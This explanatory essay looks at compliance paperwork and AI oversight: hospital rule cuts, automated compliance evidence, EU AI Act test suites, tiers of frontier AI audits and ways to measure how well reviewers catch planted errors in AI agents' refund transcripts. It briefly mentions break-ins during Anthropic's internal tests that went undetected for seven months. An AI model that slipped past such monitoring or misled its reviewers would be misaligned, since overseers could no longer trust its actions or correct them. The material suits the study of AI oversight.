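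A much larger cut followed in 2025, when the commission said it was removing another 714 hospital requirements, according to the National Quality Forum's *Joint Commission Launches a Transformative Approach to Healthcare Accreditation*. The American Hospital Association (AHA, 2025) reported a drop from 1,551 requirements to 774, but told managers of hospital cleaning and facilities that the requirements "have been consolidated, not eliminated" and that their core substance was largely intact. Its notice mainly concerns building and fire safety, where the commission has to enforce federal rules it can't waive, so the commission may have cut more of the substance elsewhere.

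The number of requirements is therefore a poor measure of how much work a hospital has to do. If one rule requires staff to test an alarm every month and another requires them to record the test, combining the rules halves the count but saves no time. A better measure would be the hours staff spend on compliance before and after the change.

One large cut also doesn't stop the growth. The clinic template that gains six items a year and loses 10% of its existing ones settles at 60 items. If the clinic cuts it to 30 and then goes back to its old habits, half of the lost items are replaced within seven years. An expiry date on each new item would raise the removal rate permanently. But a committee could renew every item without discussion, in which case the expiry dates would remove nothing and add a renewal form to the paperwork.

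### Letting the system produce the evidence

Staff usually write compliance documents by hand, and the system they describe may have changed by the time an auditor reads them. *Making AI Compliance Evidence Machine-Readable* (Cilla Ugarte, Patricio Guisado and colleagues, 2026) proposes that software collect the evidence during a model's training. The paper adds 16 fields to OSCAL, a standard format for the security records of cloud services that the US government uses. A compliance officer writes a limit into a file, the software tests the data or the model against it, and a failed test can stop the training.

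They tried this on a medical imaging system and on a credit scoring model, which used a public set of 1,000 loan records. One check on the loan data compared outcomes for different age groups as a ratio, where 1 means no difference. The ratio was 0.286, below the required 0.50, so the software recorded a risk and opened a task to fix it. Another field is for the reason behind each limit, which gives a reader something specific to dispute.

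A record showing only "pass" can still mislead. The gender check on the same data passed with a ratio of 0.818, against a minimum of 0.80. But the researchers also report separate rates for women and men, and the ratio between those rates is 0.787, which would fail. The two figures may come from different parts of the data, but a reader who saw only "pass" would have no reason to ask about the difference. The lead author works for the company that makes the tool.

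In *Governance-as-Code*, Paul and Nandy (2026) turned parts of the EU AI Act into 43 pass-or-fail tests that run before, during and after the release of a new version. They compared these automatic tests with a manual audit of two systems, a chatbot that gives advice in a regulated field and a generator of marketing text. The lawyers and engineers who did the audit found eight problems in the chatbot and four in the generator, and the automatic tests found all 12.

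The manual audit of the chatbot took 72 hours. With the automatic tests it took 18, and people spent 14 of those reviewing the failures. Most of the time therefore went to judging problems instead of looking for them, which is a better use of a reviewer. But this also limits further savings, because the audit would still need 14 hours even if the software's part took no time.

One of the chatbot's problems shows why the timing of reassessment matters. The company rebuilt the chatbot's library of documents every week without reassessing the system. Over six weeks and three rebuilds, the share of answers with invented content rose from 3.2% to 7.1% on a fixed set of 500 questions, but the company's documentation stayed the same. An automatic test caught the first rebuild by comparing digital fingerprints of the library, which change whenever a document does. The test couldn't detect whether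 the answers had got worse, so someone still had to check them.

The results are promising but cover only two systems, and Paul and Nandy report the hours for just one. Tests that miss one problem in ten would still have a 28% chance of finding all 12. A comparison with a manual audit can't reveal problems that both methods missed. And a company can't tell from the 18 hours how long it would need to write and maintain such tests for its own systems.

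### Numbers that somebody has to choose

The EU AI Act asks for "appropriate levels" of robustness, which no program can test until someone picks a number. Paul and Nandy set the minimum share of attacks that a system must withstand like this:

required rate = the higher of (industry floor) and (rate the provider claimed − allowed drop)

Suppose a provider claims that its system withstands 95% of attacks, the allowed drop is 3 points and the industry floor is 85%. The system then has to withstand 92%. If the provider had claimed only 88%, the requirement would fall to 85%. The formula therefore rewards modest claims unless the floor is high enough. But all three numbers go into the record with their sources, so an assessor can challenge them.

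Automatic evidence becomes paperwork when it proves only that a document exists. One of the 43 tests checks that the underlying model's maker has published a machine-readable summary of its training data, but a vague or inaccurate summary would pass. The volume of evidence can also grow quickly. A company that ran every test on 20 releases a week would store 860 results weekly, nearly all of them passes that nobody needs to open. Paul and Nandy warn of "misplaced confidence", since a pass covers only what someone thought to test.

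A shared format can reduce work for readers if it lets them see only what they need. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) combines more than 100,000 published test results for 5,816 AI models and provides separate views for researchers and policy staff. Its software draws on existing sources because earlier schemes that asked people to fill in new forms were never widely adopted.

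Combining the results also showed what was missing. In 96.5% of cases, the published record lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. For 98.2% of model-test pairs, only one party had reported a result. Where several organisations had reported the same measurement, their scores differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold about half the time. Software can find these gaps in seconds, but the missing information has to come from the people who ran the tests.

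### Auditors who can test the system

An outside auditor with the right access could fill some of those gaps. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent auditors use non-public information to check leading AI developers' safety and security claims. It describes four levels of assurance, each adding to the access and methods of the one before.

| Level | Typical length | What auditors can examine | What they can do with it |
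|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model, with and without some of its safeguards, and limited internal information | Run their own tests and interview key staff |
| 2 | Months at least | Some of the model's internal workings, training and testing logs, past incidents and records of decisions | Repeat a sample of the company's tests and check that the audited model is the one in use |
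| 3 | Several years | All models in full, and any area of concern | Follow the company's work continuously and find subtler errors |
| 4 | Continuous | All of the company's systems, computing hardware and decision-making | Detect deliberate attempts to deceive them |

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought level 1 was already achievable and expected level 2 to be achievable by the middle of the year. Levels 3 and 4 still needed new technology. At level 2, an auditor could repeat a result that depends on the developer's private software, which outside readers of system cards can't do.

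They want auditors to look at the whole company, since an accurate audit of one model can still misjudge the risk. A developer has many versions of its models, some of which it never releases, and small changes to a model's tools or filters can make it more dangerous. Anthropic's break-ins happened during internal tests that an outside company had helped to build. An auditor who examined only the finished product could have written an accurate report and missed them.

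The evidence for such audits comes mostly from partial examples. Brundage and colleagues report that British and American government institutes tested models before release and found safety problems, which the developers then fixed. In finance, the auditor's check under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act probably helps, but auditors failed to stop the frauds at Enron and Wirecard. Brundage and colleagues blame such failures on auditors' reliance on a few large clients. They draw a similar lesson from the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, saying that Boeing had certified too much of its own work. Some of the paper's many contributors work for organisations that assess AI models and would benefit from more demand for audits.

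Audits turn into paperwork when the auditor checks only that a policy exists and is signed, as QinetiQ's approval of the Nimrod safety case showed. Brundage and colleagues would let auditors choose their own tests, make them disclose financial ties, and look for ways to pay them that don't depend on the company they audit. They also propose a body to supervise the auditors. This body could catch careless auditors, but it would add another layer of reports, and it would need to repeat some of the auditors' tests to avoid the same weakness.

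Audit reports also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues want "living assessments, not stale PDFs", with conclusions that expire automatically when their assumptions fail. For example, an auditor might find a model safe as long as it has no internet access. If the developer later adds a web browser, an automatic check of the settings could mark the conclusion as expired that day. Itemised lists of changes would do the same for the developer's written promises.

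### If AI makes compliance cheap

Audits and safety tests cost money, which is one reason governments hesitate to require them. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* (O'Keefe and Frazier, 2026), a paper for the Institute for Law and AI, argues that AI will reduce much of that cost. AI agents could test other models for dangerous abilities, watch for incidents, write the reports a law requires and track changes in the rules. But agents can't shorten a compulsory six-month wait before a release, and some tests need people.

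A government that regulates AI early may burden small companies for little benefit, while one that waits may act only after the harm is done. Proposed "automatability triggers" are meant to ease this dilemma by letting a legislature pass a rule now that takes effect only once software can handle most of the compliance.

Their example is a law requiring permission to export models that make it much easier for a person without advanced training to engineer a pathogen. Experts currently have to do much of the testing by hand. The law would take effect one month after the US commerce secretary found that a suitable automatic test existed. The test could wrongly flag no more than 1% of harmless models and miss no more than 1% of dangerous ones. It would also have to be available to every company the law covers for at most $10,000 per model, and produce a summary that a person could easily check.

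The accuracy condition would be hard to verify. To be 95% confident that a test misses no more than 1% of dangerous models, officials would have to try it on about 300 models already known to be dangerous and find no misses. That many are unlikely to exist. The draft leaves the decision to the secretary's "reasonable discretion", so officials could accept weaker proof. If they insisted on strong proof, the law might never take effect. O'Keefe and Frazier acknowledge that dangerous abilities could arrive before the tools that test for them, in which case a trigger would delay the law too long.

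The prediction that compliance costs will fall assumes that the amount of regulation stays the same. If a hypothetical company files one report a year for each requirement, and a regulator spends an hour reading each report, every new requirement adds a report and an hour of reading each year.

| | Before AI | With AI, same rules | With AI, three times as many rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements | 100 | 100 | 300 |
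| Company's cost for each | $10,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Company's total cost | $1 million | $100,000 | $300,000 |
| Regulator's reading hours | 100 | 100 | 300 |

Even with three times as many rules, the company saves 70%. The rules would have to increase tenfold to cancel its saving. But the regulator needs three times as many hours, or tools that cut the time per report by two-thirds.

The chatbot audit suggests a smaller saving. If hours rise in step with the number of requirements, a fourfold increase would return the audit from 18 hours to its original 72. People would then spend 56 of those hours reviewing failures.

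It is uncertain whether lower compliance costs lead to more rules. The insurer Cigna made stricter demands after AI scribes spread, but that is only one possible example. O'Keefe and Frazier expect one opposite effect, because better tools could let regulators ask for the specific facts they need instead of broad disclosures. The outcome depends largely on whether the people who write the rules also have to read the reports.

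O'Keefe and Frazier do want regulators to have matching tools. AI could answer companies' questions about a rule within moments, compare many versions of a draft rule, and summarise companies' comments. But companies could also use AI to write those comments, and the exchange could then grow very large without officials learning much from it. O'Keefe and Frazier accept that people should do some government tasks without AI.

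An automatability trigger limits what a company pays to comply but not how much a regulator has to read. A legislature could also delay a reporting rule until the regulator has shown, on trial reports with planted errors, that it can find most of the errors in time to act.

O'Keefe and Frazier also suggest that companies using an approved tool properly might face fewer inspections, or that courts might presume they had complied. That would encourage companies to adopt good tools, but a company could come to think that owning the tool was all it had to do. O'Keefe and Frazier would deny these benefits to any company that gave the tool incomplete or misleading information. Inspectors would still have to visit some of these companies to check what information they had given it.

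### Measuring what reviewers find

The company behind the chatbot could have reported that people reviewed its answers every day, but they read only 50 of about 12,000, or 0.4%. Estimating the share of bad answers to within five percentage points, with 95% confidence, can take a sample of about 370. At 50 answers a day, the team would need more than a week to read that many. To get a reliable figure, it would have to read more each day or wait longer for the result.

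Three measures would reveal more than the number of reviews:

- the time from an event to its detection;
- the share of planted problems that reviewers find;
- the share of reviews that change a decision.

Two invented companies use AI agents to pay customers' refunds. Each keeps 10,000 transcripts a month, and its reviewers open 1,000 and file a form for each one. Testers at each company plant 50 transcripts in which an agent pays the wrong person. At company A, reviewers open transcripts at random at the end of the month and start with the agent's own summary. At company B, software picks out suspicious transcripts every day, and reviewers look at the payments before they read the agent's explanation.

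| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts kept | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Review forms filed | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Planted problems that reviewers opened | 5 of 50 | 40 of 50 |
| Planted problems that reviewers reported | 2 | 32 |
| Share of planted problems found | 4% | 64% |
| Typical time from payment to report | 16 days | 1 day |
| Reviews that changed a decision | 3 (0.3%) | 50 (5%) |

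Company B finds 16 times as many of the planted problems as company A, a gap much too large to be chance with 50 planted at each. If a bank can reverse a payment only within a week, company A also finds most of its problems too late to reverse the payment. An inspector who counted transcripts and forms would miss these differences and rate the companies equally.

The share of problems found is the share that are in transcripts reviewers open, multiplied by the share of those that reviewers recognise. For company A that is 10% × 40% = 4%, and for company B it is 80% × 80% = 64%. Company A should first improve how it chooses transcripts. Choosing them as well as company B does would raise its result to 32% with the same reviewers. Perfect reviewers would raise it only to 10%, because nine out of ten problems would still be in transcripts they never open.

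Planted problems work only if they resemble real ones. Reviewers may learn to recognise them, and a manager who wants a good score may plant easy ones. An outside auditor could design the problems instead, using real incidents as models. Testers also need a reliable way to remove the planted problems afterwards, particularly from medical records, where another doctor might act on a false entry.

Detection time can make a bad system look good, because it covers only the problems that somebody eventually finds. A company that misses 90% of its problems and finds the rest in an hour can report an average of one hour. Anthropic took seven months to discover its January break-in, and it could not have counted that delay until it found the transcript. Planted problems help here too, because testers know when each one happened and can count those that nobody has found yet.

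The share of reviews that change a decision is the easiest measure to misread. A low share may mean that reviewers aren't paying attention or that the work is good. Similarly, inspectors may rarely cite a hospital rule because it is useless or because hospitals obey it. If managers reward a high share, reviewers can reach it by asking for trivial changes. Company A's reviewers found only 4% of the planted problems, so its 0.3% share is very little evidence of how well its agents behave. If they had found most of the problems, the low share would be good news.
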